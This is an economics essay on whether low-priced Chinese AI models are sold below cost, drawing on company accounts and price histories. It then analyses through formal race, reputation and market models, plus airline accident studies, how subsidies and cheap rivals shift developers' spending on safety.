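OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), which drew on audited accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts revenue at $13 billion, so OpenAI covered about 38% of its spending that year. Its operating loss reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as 张 reports in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026). Anthropic made a small operating profit in the same quarter, according to 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026).

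The table compares revenue with operating costs, including research, and leaves out changes in the value of financial instruments.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Share of full cost that revenue covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2026 | $142 million | 26.4% | 31% | Z.ai |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | $117 million | 17.9% | 26% | MiniMax |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | 39% (first quarter) | 35% | 张 |
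| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Over $11.5 billion | Not reported | Just over 100% | 每经网 |

By this measure, OpenAI looks much more like Z.ai than like Anthropic. If Z.ai's prices are predatory because the company loses money, then OpenAI's are too, unless it matters who pays for the losses.

The accounts also give some evidence of how much state support the companies receive. Companies often record government grants as other income. Z.ai's other income was 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, much of it bank interest, and MiniMax's was $8 million. Even if all of it had been government grants, it would have covered only about 2% of either company's loss. Other support could be harder to see, because a company may deduct a grant from the cost it was meant to cover, and cheap computing power would lower the cost of sales. Z.ai also owed banks 2.2 billion yuan, and state banks might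 have lent to it at below-market rates. A discount of three percentage points on that debt would save Z.ai about 67 million yuan a year, which is small next to its loss of 2.1 billion yuan in six months.

### Other reasons for low prices

Efficiency may explain much of the price gap between Chinese and American models. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports estimates by the bank UBS that some Chinese models use up to about 10% of their weights for each token, against 15–30% for some American ones. UBS also estimated that leading Chinese providers use over 70% of their chip capacity, against 40–50% for the industry. For two models of equal size, using 10% of the weights instead of 20% halves the computing needed, and using 70% of chip capacity instead of 45% cuts the remaining cost by about a third. Together, these differences cut the cost per token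 by about two-thirds. That is close to the gap per task between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, though models differ in size and UBS's figures are estimates. UBS also estimated gross margins of 20–40% on Chinese API sales, which fits Z.ai's accounts.

Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese developers had pursued efficiency largely because export controls and a shortage of capital left them with fewer chips.

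Release dates explain some of the remaining price gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or by two-thirds every five months. A new Chinese model could therefore cost a third as much as an equally good American model released five months earlier, even if both developers charged only what their models cost to run. Price comparisons should use models released at about the same time.

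The price war in China is harder to reconcile with costs. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99% in late May. Tencent then cut the price of one of its own by nearly 70%, and Alibaba offered half-price access to its newest. Xiaomi's costs surely did not fall by 99%, so either the old price was far above the cost of serving the model or the new one was below it. However, these companies were mainly competing with each other for customers in China, and their cuts may have hurt foreign rivals without being aimed at them.

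A cheap model, even one sold at a loss, can also help Alibaba sell cloud computing. Kotasthane and colleagues quote its chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open models create demand for computing power. Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) reports that Alibaba's first-quarter cloud revenue grew 38% from a year earlier to 41.6 billion yuan. An assessor should therefore judge Alibaba's model prices together with its cloud profits. Z.ai and Moonshot have no comparable business, and Tsai said that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open ones.

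Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lowers the cost of development but not the cost of serving. If a Chinese developer copied abilities that an American rival paid to create, its low price might cover all of its own costs while the rival bore a large part of the true cost. The rival would have a grievance, but this would be neither a subsidy nor below-cost pricing. Distillation also only partly explains low prices. Chan said that it was serious but could improve models only so far, and pointed to original research that Chinese labs had published.

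### Do price rises look like recouping losses?

In classic predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices to recover its losses. Prices for several Chinese models did rise in 2026. China Daily (2026) reported that a JP Morgan analyst put the increase in Z.ai's token price at 83% by the start of April. DeepSeek's increase was steeper. In *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, karozieminski (2026) recorded an output price of $0.87 for V4-Pro on August 5. Eleven days later, the price rose to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times.

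The longer price history makes the increase look less sinister. Apidog gives the launch price in April as $3.48, so DeepSeek first cut its price by 75% and then, in August, returned to roughly where it had started. The version sold in August was also better. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to DeepSeek, attributed the increase to a shortage of capacity, not to higher costs per token. Peak rates during the Chinese working day fit that explanation, but the price also more than doubled at times when capacity should have been plentiful. DeepSeek may have decided to stop selling close to or below cost.

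DeepSeek's rivals were also still in the market when it raised its price. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing, and other Chinese developers were still cutting their prices. In the same month, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash, which outperformed GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. By November, DeepInfra was listing DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash at $0.60 per million output tokens, less than V4-Pro cost before the rise, although V4.1 Flash scores higher on Artificial Analysis' index. A customer who wanted a fixed level of ability therefore paid less after the supposed recoupment than before it.

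Open weights also limit what a developer can charge. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to it. If DeepSeek charges much more than the model costs to run, customers can move to a cheaper host. This protection for customers weakens as the model ages, because other hosts can't undercut DeepSeek's price for the next model unless DeepSeek releases those weights on similar terms.

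For this reason, a change of licence is a better warning sign of predatory pricing than a price rise. Moonshot let small and medium-sized users run Kimi K3 themselves but limited the right of large cloud companies, the ones best able to undercut it, to sell the model as a service. Moonshot also had an ordinary commercial reason to want a share of those companies' income from the model. Kotasthane and colleagues expect the Chinese state to begin restricting open releases around late 2028, for example by delaying them abroad, once Chinese companies have consolidated and foreign users depend on their models. A developer that closed its best models, raised prices and faced fewer rivals would fit the pattern of predatory pricing much better than any Chinese developer did in 2026.

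### The answer for each cost measure

Most of the leading Chinese prices in late 2026 are probably not below serving cost. The evidence is strongest for Z.ai, whose accounts cover API sales directly, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at peak rates. It is weaker for Moonshot. Some earlier or promotional prices probably were below serving cost, including Z.ai's API prices in early 2025. DeepSeek's prices between May and August 2026 may also have been below it.

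Z.ai, MiniMax and OpenAI all sell well below full cost. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts, so outsiders cannot be sure about them, but DeepSeek probably would not have raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026 if sales already paid for its research. Where the funding is visible, investors and lenders cover most of the shortfall, and known grants cover very little.

American developers should therefore not expect cheap Chinese models to disappear if Beijing withdraws its support. A developer whose price covers its serving cost can keep selling its existing models, even if it can no longer afford to train new ones.

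## What a subsidy does to safety in a race for capability

Since cheap models would probably stay on the market even without state money, their effect on safety depends on how other developers respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal argument that developers will cut corners. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much a team minds losing. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team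 could match the leader's score only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. It gains nothing by doing this, because it values the leader's success at half its own, so a 60% chance that the leader succeeds is as good to it as a 30% chance that it succeeds itself. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader still wins, but its safety falls to 0.2.

### A race with a price for computing

Armstrong and colleagues left money out, so a subsidy can enter their model only as a smaller lead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a price. Each developer buys computing power at r per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety:

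p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how much extra computing improves the result. At 0.5, doubling the result takes four times the computing. The last exponent, θ, is the safety-performance tradeoff, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system equally safe. At zero, performance has no effect on safety. θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

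A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the developers' performance. With twice the performance of its only rival, it wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. Each developer chooses Xp and Xs to maximize its payoff:

u = σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp)

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens. Jensen and colleagues calculated σ in two ways. If any developer can cause a disaster, σ is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one, so two developers that are each 90% safe are jointly 81% safe. If only the winner can cause a disaster, σ is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each developer is to win, which gives 90% for the same pair. (In that case the developer's own safety replaces σ in the first term.) The product suits harms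 that any capable model could do, such as helping with a cyberattack. The average suits a danger that appears only with the first system to reach some decisive level.

### When computing gets cheaper for everyone

If the developers are identical and all pay the same price, a lower price makes a disaster more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its computing for both performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Its performance rises by 41%. The extra safety computing alone would also raise its safety odds by 41%, but the higher performance offsets some or all of that gain.

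| Case | Safety odds | One developer avoids disaster | Two such developers both avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 90% | 81% |
| Both inputs doubled, θ = 0.5 | 10.7 | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| Both inputs doubled, θ = 2 | 6.4 | 86.4% | 74.7% |

This example only shows how the formulas scale. It is not an equilibrium, because a developer facing a new price would also change how it splits its computing. To keep its odds at 9 after doubling Xp, the developer would need 41% more safety computing at θ = 0.5, but four times as much at θ = 2. In equilibrium, it weighs the cost of the extra safety computing against the risk of losing the race.

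The same arithmetic works in reverse. If θ is 2 and the developer halves both inputs, including its safety spending, its odds of being safe rise to 12.7, a probability of 92.7%. So a cut in a developer's safety budget does not prove that its models have become more dangerous. An assessor also has to know how capability changed.

Much therefore depends on θ, but there is little evidence about it. Jensen and colleagues thought a substantial tradeoff was probably more likely. But they also cited a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless scaled similarly with size. That result suggests a weaker tradeoff. A harmless chatbot from 2022 is very different from a safe system that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, so I would not rely much on the result for frontier models.

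### When only one developer gets the subsidy

State support normally reaches only some developers. When Jensen and colleagues lowered the price for one developer alone, safety at first fell, unless θ was low. But as that developer's price approached zero, the probability of a safe outcome approached 100% at every value of θ they plotted. At that point its rivals can barely compete, so it can spend its cheap computing on safety instead of performance. This requires that the developer loses something in a disaster and that the prize does not grow with performance, because a developer that wants powerful AI soon for its own sake would keep spending on performance.

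The documented Chinese subsidies, such as computing vouchers, are far from overwhelming. If the model applies, they fall in the modest range, where a subsidy can make safety worse.

The effect also depends on which developer gets the money. Suppose one developer gets more performance from the same computing (a higher B). If θ is high, subsidizing this developer is safer than giving the same subsidy to its rival, because a longer lead takes some pressure off it, while subsidizing the rival brings the two closer and tempts both to invest less in safety. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the less productive one is safer, because both would invest in safety anyway and a wider gap would push the weaker developer to invest less. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1. Even the safer of the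 two subsidies can be worse than none. In one illustration, where one developer was twice as productive and the subsidized developer paid half price, having no subsidy was safest at high θ.

Chinese developers may do rather well on B, which measures performance per unit of computing, because a shortage of chips forced them to be efficient. Most of their models trail the best American ones, but their handicap looks more like a high r than a low B. A state that pays part of their chip bill may be offsetting some of the effect of export controls instead of giving them an advantage over American rivals.

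Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the more cautious of two developers is safer, as intuition suggests, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the cautious developer does. If the two disagree only somewhat, subsidizing the less cautious one can be safer. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious one is not guaranteed to be safer, even when the two disagree widely.

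The intuition fails more often when caution means expecting a disaster to do more harm (a higher d). Subsidizing the cautious developer puts its reckless rival behind, and the rival may cut more corners than the cautious developer can make up for. Subsidizing the reckless developer gives it a lead that lets it take more care, while the cautious one gives up less safety to keep pace than the reckless one would. So even someone sure that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones can't conclude from this model that subsidizing the Chinese ones reduces safety.

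Jensen and colleagues did not prove these four claims. They could not solve the model algebraically, so they solved it numerically at selected parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested. The model also assumes that computing is the only input, the prize is fixed, each developer chooses once, and no developer can enter or leave the race. The last assumption is a serious limitation for China, where public money may have mattered most by bringing so many developers into the market.

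### Cheap inputs and cheap outputs

A computing subsidy lowers a developer's costs, while a cheap model lowers its rivals' earnings. These two effects can push safety in opposite directions.

To see why, replace the prize of 1 with a prize of V and divide the whole payoff by V, which does not change the developer's best choice:

u/V = σ·q − (1 − σ)·(d/V) − (r/V)·(Xs + Xp)

This is the original formula with d/V in place of d and r/V in place of r. If cheap competition halves the prize, developers should act as though the prize were unchanged but computing cost twice as much and a disaster were twice as bad. The worse disaster favors safety, and so does more expensive computing if θ is above α/β. Lost revenue can therefore weaken racing, most clearly when θ is high, which is where cheap computing does the most harm. When θ is low, more expensive computing works against safety, so the net effect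 is unclear.

This is an inference from the model, not one of the four claims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores a related idea, using the Armstrong model to study what happens if the winner has to give up part of its prize.

The form of the support also matters. A voucher that pays a share of each computing bill lowers r. A lump-sum grant doesn't, and it would change nothing in this model because developers can already buy all the computing they find worthwhile. Real developers, however, run short of money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) allow for this in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by giving each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI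 sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes a critical point. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explained that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms because each has room to pursue both goals.

With few firms, then, lost revenue could make AI less safe, which is the opposite of what happens when the prize shrinks. The effect depends on whether lost sales reduce a developer's budget or the prize it is competing for. Anthropic roughly covers its costs from revenue, so lost sales would cut its budget directly. OpenAI relies heavily on investors, who are paying for a share of the future prize.

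### Prizes that cheap models do not shrink

Developers and governments are racing partly for gains that have little to do with selling tokens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first to reach AGI gains decisive military, political and economic dominance, and that fear of coming second leads both sides to drop safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

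Suppose the prize is worth 100, with 80 from strategic value and 20 from future sales. A price war that halves the value of those sales reduces the prize to 90, so r/V and d/V rise by only 11% and developers race almost as hard as before. If the whole prize came from future sales, the same price war would double both ratios.

The strategic prize matters more to governments than to companies, which would collect only part of it. But a government that values the prize highly can pay companies to keep racing after their sales fall. The assumption that the winner gains total dominance is also extreme. If second place is still worth a good deal, developers are under less pressure to drop safeguards.

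### Later models that change the result

Lost revenue does not always slow a race, even when the prize is purely commercial. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that advance their technology, with each advance adding to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. The firms pay nothing for computing. Each keeps going as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the added risk. If cheap AI models halved profits at every level of capability, the proportional gains would stay the same, so the firms would stop at the same point as before.

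Cheap models are more likely to take routine work first, though, and that can make a developer more willing to take risks. Suppose a developer makes $100 million and would make $120 million after an advance that carries a 25% risk of disaster. It should stop, because a 75% chance of $120 million is worth only $90 million. Now suppose a cheap model takes away $50 million of routine business whether or not the developer advances. Stopping would leave it with $50 million, but a 75% chance of $70 million is worth $52.5 million, so it takes the risk. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit an assumption in the model that a rival's progress never lowers a firm's proportional gain from advancing.

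Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much the contest for a prize contributes to a race. Each lab decides how much of its computing to put into capability research, while safety stays at 5%. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative risk by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is now the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early helps a lab win, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. With three labs, Gan's figures give a threshold of 8.3% a month. If the labs chose one common pace to maximize their joint payoff, it would be 0.25%.

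| Scenario | Share of computing for capability research | Months to get from automated coding to superhuman AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
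| Common pace for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the individual figures, which are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would choose 50%. In Gan's model, if a subsidy keeps a third lab in a race that would otherwise have two, the chance of catastrophe rises by 22 percentage points. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms increase both speed and risk. This effect may be the strongest theoretical reason to worry about subsidies, but the Jensen model can't show it because no one can enter.

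In Gan's formula, the effect of lost revenue on the labs' speed also depends on which revenue they lose. Half of what the labs stand to lose is the prize, and half is value that each lab keeps even if another one wins. If cheap competition halved only the prize, the threshold would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month and the labs would slow down. If it halved both parts, π would stay the same and the labs would continue at the same speed.

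Many cheap models are also open, which in theory could end the race. Gan showed that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But releasing a model's weights does not reveal all the research behind it, and the leading American developers keep their best models closed, so they can still gain a lead by moving faster.

Secrecy can also weaken restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms always race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so a firm's expectations about its rival matter a great deal. The longer firms can hide new capabilities before deployment, the harder restraint becomes, because a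 firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A developer that disclosed nothing about its unreleased models, whether state-backed or private, could therefore weaken restraint more through secrecy than through its prices.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety when they learn that they are close. A cheap model that unexpectedly matches the leaders on benchmarks could therefore lead developers to cut safety.

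A developer that is behind has its own reasons to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe kind. This suggests that a subsidy that helps a follower catch up could make the follower safer, even as it makes the leader nervous. But unsafe choices in the game risked only the player's own results, so the game is a loose analogy for a disaster that hits everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its model of rival states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could lead it to deploy the technology.

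Release dates depend on how much a developer gains by being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. A large first-mover advantage can make both release too early. But if tests are imprecise and the systems are similar, a firm may prefer to wait and see whether its rival's release goes wrong. Cheap substitutes that are easy to switch to would reduce the first-mover advantage, and so the incentive to release early. Distillation may encourage early release because it makes AI systems more alike, and in the paper's analysis an early rush is more likely when the two systems share the same risks.

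## What a cheap rival does to safety when customers choose on price and quality

The race models assume that developers compete for a prize that goes mostly to whoever arrives first. In most AI sales, however, a company compares several models on price and quality, buys one, and switches if it turns out badly. Safety is part of quality, but customers often can't judge it before they buy.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why a seller might maintain quality even if customers cannot check it in advance and no court will enforce its promises. A seller that secretly skimps on quality saves money once, then loses its customers when they find out. It stays honest only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the saving, so its price has to exceed its costs by enough to make the customers worth keeping.

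Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping safety tests on its next model, and it discounts future profits at 10% a year. A margin of $1 million a year, forever, is worth $10 million today ($1 million ÷ 0.10), so the developer needs at least that margin to have a financial reason to run the tests. With a margin of $2 million, its customers are worth $20 million, which is more than it would save by skipping them. If a cheap rival forces the margin down to $0.5 million, its customers are worth only $5 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable.

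In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, Shapiro derived the same condition as a formula:

margin needed = r × (cost of the promised quality − cost of the lowest quality the seller can get away with)

Here r is the discount rate. If customers may not notice skimping, r has to be divided by the chance that they do. With a one-in-four chance, the developer above needs a margin of $4 million instead of $1 million to have a reason not to skimp. It would therefore have skimped even before the cheap rival arrived, when its margin was $2 million. So a fall in margins matters most for safety features where customers notice skimping fairly often, but only after they have bought.

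A legal minimum standard limits how much a seller can save by skimping, so the seller needs a smaller margin to stay honest. If a rule cut the possible saving from $10 million to $4 million, a margin of $0.4 million would be enough, and the developer would stay honest even after the price war.

### Which margin counts

Klein and Leffler measured the margin against the costs a seller could avoid by leaving the market, so it differs from the profit in a company's accounts. Those costs include research on the next model but not money already spent on training, which leaving wouldn't recover. By that measure OpenAI has no margin at present, since its revenue is far below its full cost. Its reason to protect its reputation is the profit it expects later. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller margin today, because it has more future sales to lose.

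The argument fails when everyone knows the date a seller will close. In its last year the seller has no future sales to lose, so it cuts quality. Customers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality, so the seller has no reason to be honest the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. An uncertain closing date can prevent this, but a developer that is visibly running out of money still has much less reason to protect its reputation.

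Klein and Leffler's own model provides an objection to this argument. Customers who know what quality costs should distrust a price too low to keep a seller honest, so a cheap rival should not win over anyone who needs quality they cannot check. But few customers know what it costs to run a language model. Chinese developers also seem to have lower costs, so their low prices could include a margin large enough to keep them honest.

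### When customers can see how safe a model is

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that customers know how safe a model is when they negotiate the price. One developer sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost and the developer does not. Events happen in this order:

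1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents cost, and β is how quickly they fall with more training. The agency's own safety data is k and the developer's is n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the developer's data less useful because it is not specific to travel agencies.

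Each agency adds data until more would cost more than it saves. An agency that wants a total of 100 units adds 40 if the developer's data is worth 60 units to it, and none if that data is worth 140. Extra safety training by the developer therefore never reduces the total.

The developer recovers its safety spending through the fee, because it gets a share of the agency's gains from using the model. Suppose its share is half, and extra training would save each of ten agencies $100,000. The developer could collect another $500,000 in fees, so it will do the training if it costs $400,000 but not if it costs $700,000, even though the agencies would save $1 million in total. The agencies would be better off paying for the training jointly, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy also found that a developer invests less in safety when it charges by the token, as most do, than when it charges a flat subscription.

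Competition between the agencies makes them spend more on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes business from the others and gains more than the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, its gain is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's gain, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, that is 2.3 times. If β is 1, each agency aims for about 50% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit. But competition also shrinks each agency's sales, which reduces the benefit of cutting costs, so adding agencies can reduce the total.

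### A second developer or a free model

In an appendix, Tsoy discusses a different kind of competition, from a cheap rival to the developer. The rival gives the agencies a better alternative, so they negotiate lower fees, but the developer's safety investment does not change. In the example, the developer's total fees might fall from $5 million to $3 million, but the extra training would still bring in another $500,000.

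The reputation argument leads to the opposite conclusion because it assumes that customers learn how safe a model is only after they pay for it. In that case, only the fear of losing future profits keeps a developer careful, and a price war reduces those profits. If customers can see how safe the model is before they pay, the developer earns more for each safety improvement, however low its price.

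Tsoy's result also depends on there being some cost to switching between models. Without one, competition would push fees down to the serving cost and developers would leave the market. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such cost in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. A company that builds a product on one model learns how that model behaves and where it fails, and much of this knowledge may be useless with another model.

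The developer also has to keep enough customers. If it loses five of its ten agencies, the extra training brings in only $250,000, so it will no longer spend $400,000 on it. Fees can also fall too low to pay for the safety work. Tsoy considers a possible entrant that would match the developer's safety and charge just enough to cover its own costs. Under that threat, a developer that charges subscription fees makes a profit only if its number of customers times its share of their gains is more than 1. With a half share, it needs at least three customers, which a large developer would easily have.

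Free open-weight models also lower the price for agencies that stay with the developer, and the developer's safety investment is unchanged. An agency that switches to the free model has to do more of the safety training itself. If the developer's data was worth 60 units, the agency had been adding 40 and now does all 100, so the total is the same. If the data was worth 140, the total falls to 100. This assumes that the free model comes with only basic safety training, which is not true of every open-weight model.

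Xu and colleagues also studied how an established developer sets its price when it expects a competitor. If customers learn little from using its model, the developer charges a high fee now and lets them leave later. If they learn a lot, it charges a low fee so that they gain experience and stay. A low price can therefore be an ordinary way to keep customers.

In Xu and colleagues' model, a subsidy for customers, such as China's help with the cost of API access, can lead a developer to give up its low-fee strategy, raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less about its AI model. Customers then pay more despite the subsidy and do less work to adapt the AI model to their product. The analysis does not cover safety, but adapting an AI model includes checking how it behaves, so customers could also do less safety work.

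### Moving up-market

A cheap rival can also push a developer up-market. Suppose the developer has 100 customers and earns $5,000 from each. A more reliable version of its model would cost $200,000 to develop. Eighty customers would pay $1,000 extra for it, and the other twenty would pay $12,000 extra.

If the developer can charge only one price, the better version isn't worth building. A $1,000 increase would bring in $100,000, half the cost of the better version. A $12,000 increase would bring in $240,000 from the twenty customers but drive away the other eighty, who provide $400,000 in profit. Once a cheap model has taken the eighty, the developer no longer loses them by raising its price, so it builds the better version and makes $40,000 on it. Its model becomes more reliable, although its total profit falls from $500,000 to $140,000.

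This result depends on how much extra the remaining customers would pay. If each of the twenty would pay only $8,000 extra, they would bring in $160,000 and the developer would not build the better version. The result also depends on the developer charging a single price. Most developers sell several models, and a developer that could have offered both versions from the start would have built the better one before the cheap rival arrived.

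Having to rely on reputation also makes it harder for a developer to move up-market. In Shapiro's formula, a seller that promises higher quality needs a higher margin, because it could save more by breaking the promise. Developers can therefore move up-market most easily by offering kinds of reliability that customers can test for themselves.

### The safety customers do not pay for

Customers will pay to keep their data from leaking and to avoid errors that cost them money, such as a wrong figure in a contract or an agent that deletes their files. Tsoy's travel agencies care about bad advice to travellers because it damages their own business.

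Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect outsiders than for safeguards that protect them. Suppose a safeguard against helping hackers costs $5 million. It would save the developer's customers $2 million, because a few of them would otherwise be hacked, and save everyone else $20 million. The customers would pay at most $2 million for it, so the developer would lose money on the safeguard whatever its rivals charge. Some customers would even pay to avoid it. For instance, a security firm that tests its clients' networks may prefer a model that never refuses a request about hacking.

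A cheap rival can therefore increase one kind of safety spending while reducing the other. A developer that moves up-market might double its budget for reliability, cut its work on misuse, and still spend more on safety overall, so an assessor who saw only the total would miss the cut. The two kinds overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably makes fewer serious mistakes and is probably also easier to control.

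The law can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for customers or developers. If customers were liable for half of the $20 million, they would pay up to $12 million for the safeguard. Which of the two is liable matters less. Tsoy found that moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability can increase safety investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest. It works best for harms that more training can prevent. The analysis leaves out catastrophes, which could cost far more than any company could pay.

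### The middle and the top of the market

Mid-priced developers are the most exposed to cheap models. The Next Web's *The 'death zone'* (2026) describes American companies that charge too much to compete with free Chinese models but are not good enough to command a premium price. These companies have thin margins and may not last long, the two conditions under which reputation does least to protect quality.

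The Next Web lists three ways out, and each would affect safety differently. A developer that specializes, for example in medical software, would have customers who care about errors and can test for them. One that tries to reach the frontier would join the race described in the previous section. One that builds a business around open models would depend on someone else's safety training and have to fill any gaps itself.

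Developers at the top of the market have more room to spend on safety, since many customers still pay their higher prices. According to The Next Web, American labs argue that the most valuable work is moving towards agents and other tools, where customers will still pay for trust. The labs have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an agent that can change a company's files can do more damage than a chatbot. Reputation probably still protects the safety that these customers can see, but it protects everyone else much less.

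### Airline profits and accidents

Airline data allow a direct test of whether lower profits reduce safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also controlled for differences such as flight length, experience, foreign routes and flying in Alaska.

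A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the low accident rates.

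The link was clearest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 16% to 21% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect, though accidents were too rare to prove that the two groups differed. The groups did differ in reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986, when a margin one point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but more at large ones. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, which weakens this evidence.

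Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or regulators may watch them more closely. The first reason could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised very large sums. The second is less certain to apply, because no AI regulator has nearly as much inspection experience as the aviation authorities.

A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University, which announced the results. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen's explanation was that managers close to a target may trim safety spending to reach it, without consciously deciding to take risks. If AI developers behave similarly, a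 modest loss of sales just before a stock market listing could be more dangerous than a collapse in sales.

Both studies concern a kind of safety that customers care about a great deal. The public hears about a plane crash and learns whose plane it was, but when an AI model helps a criminal, the public may never learn which model was involved, or even that the criminal used one.

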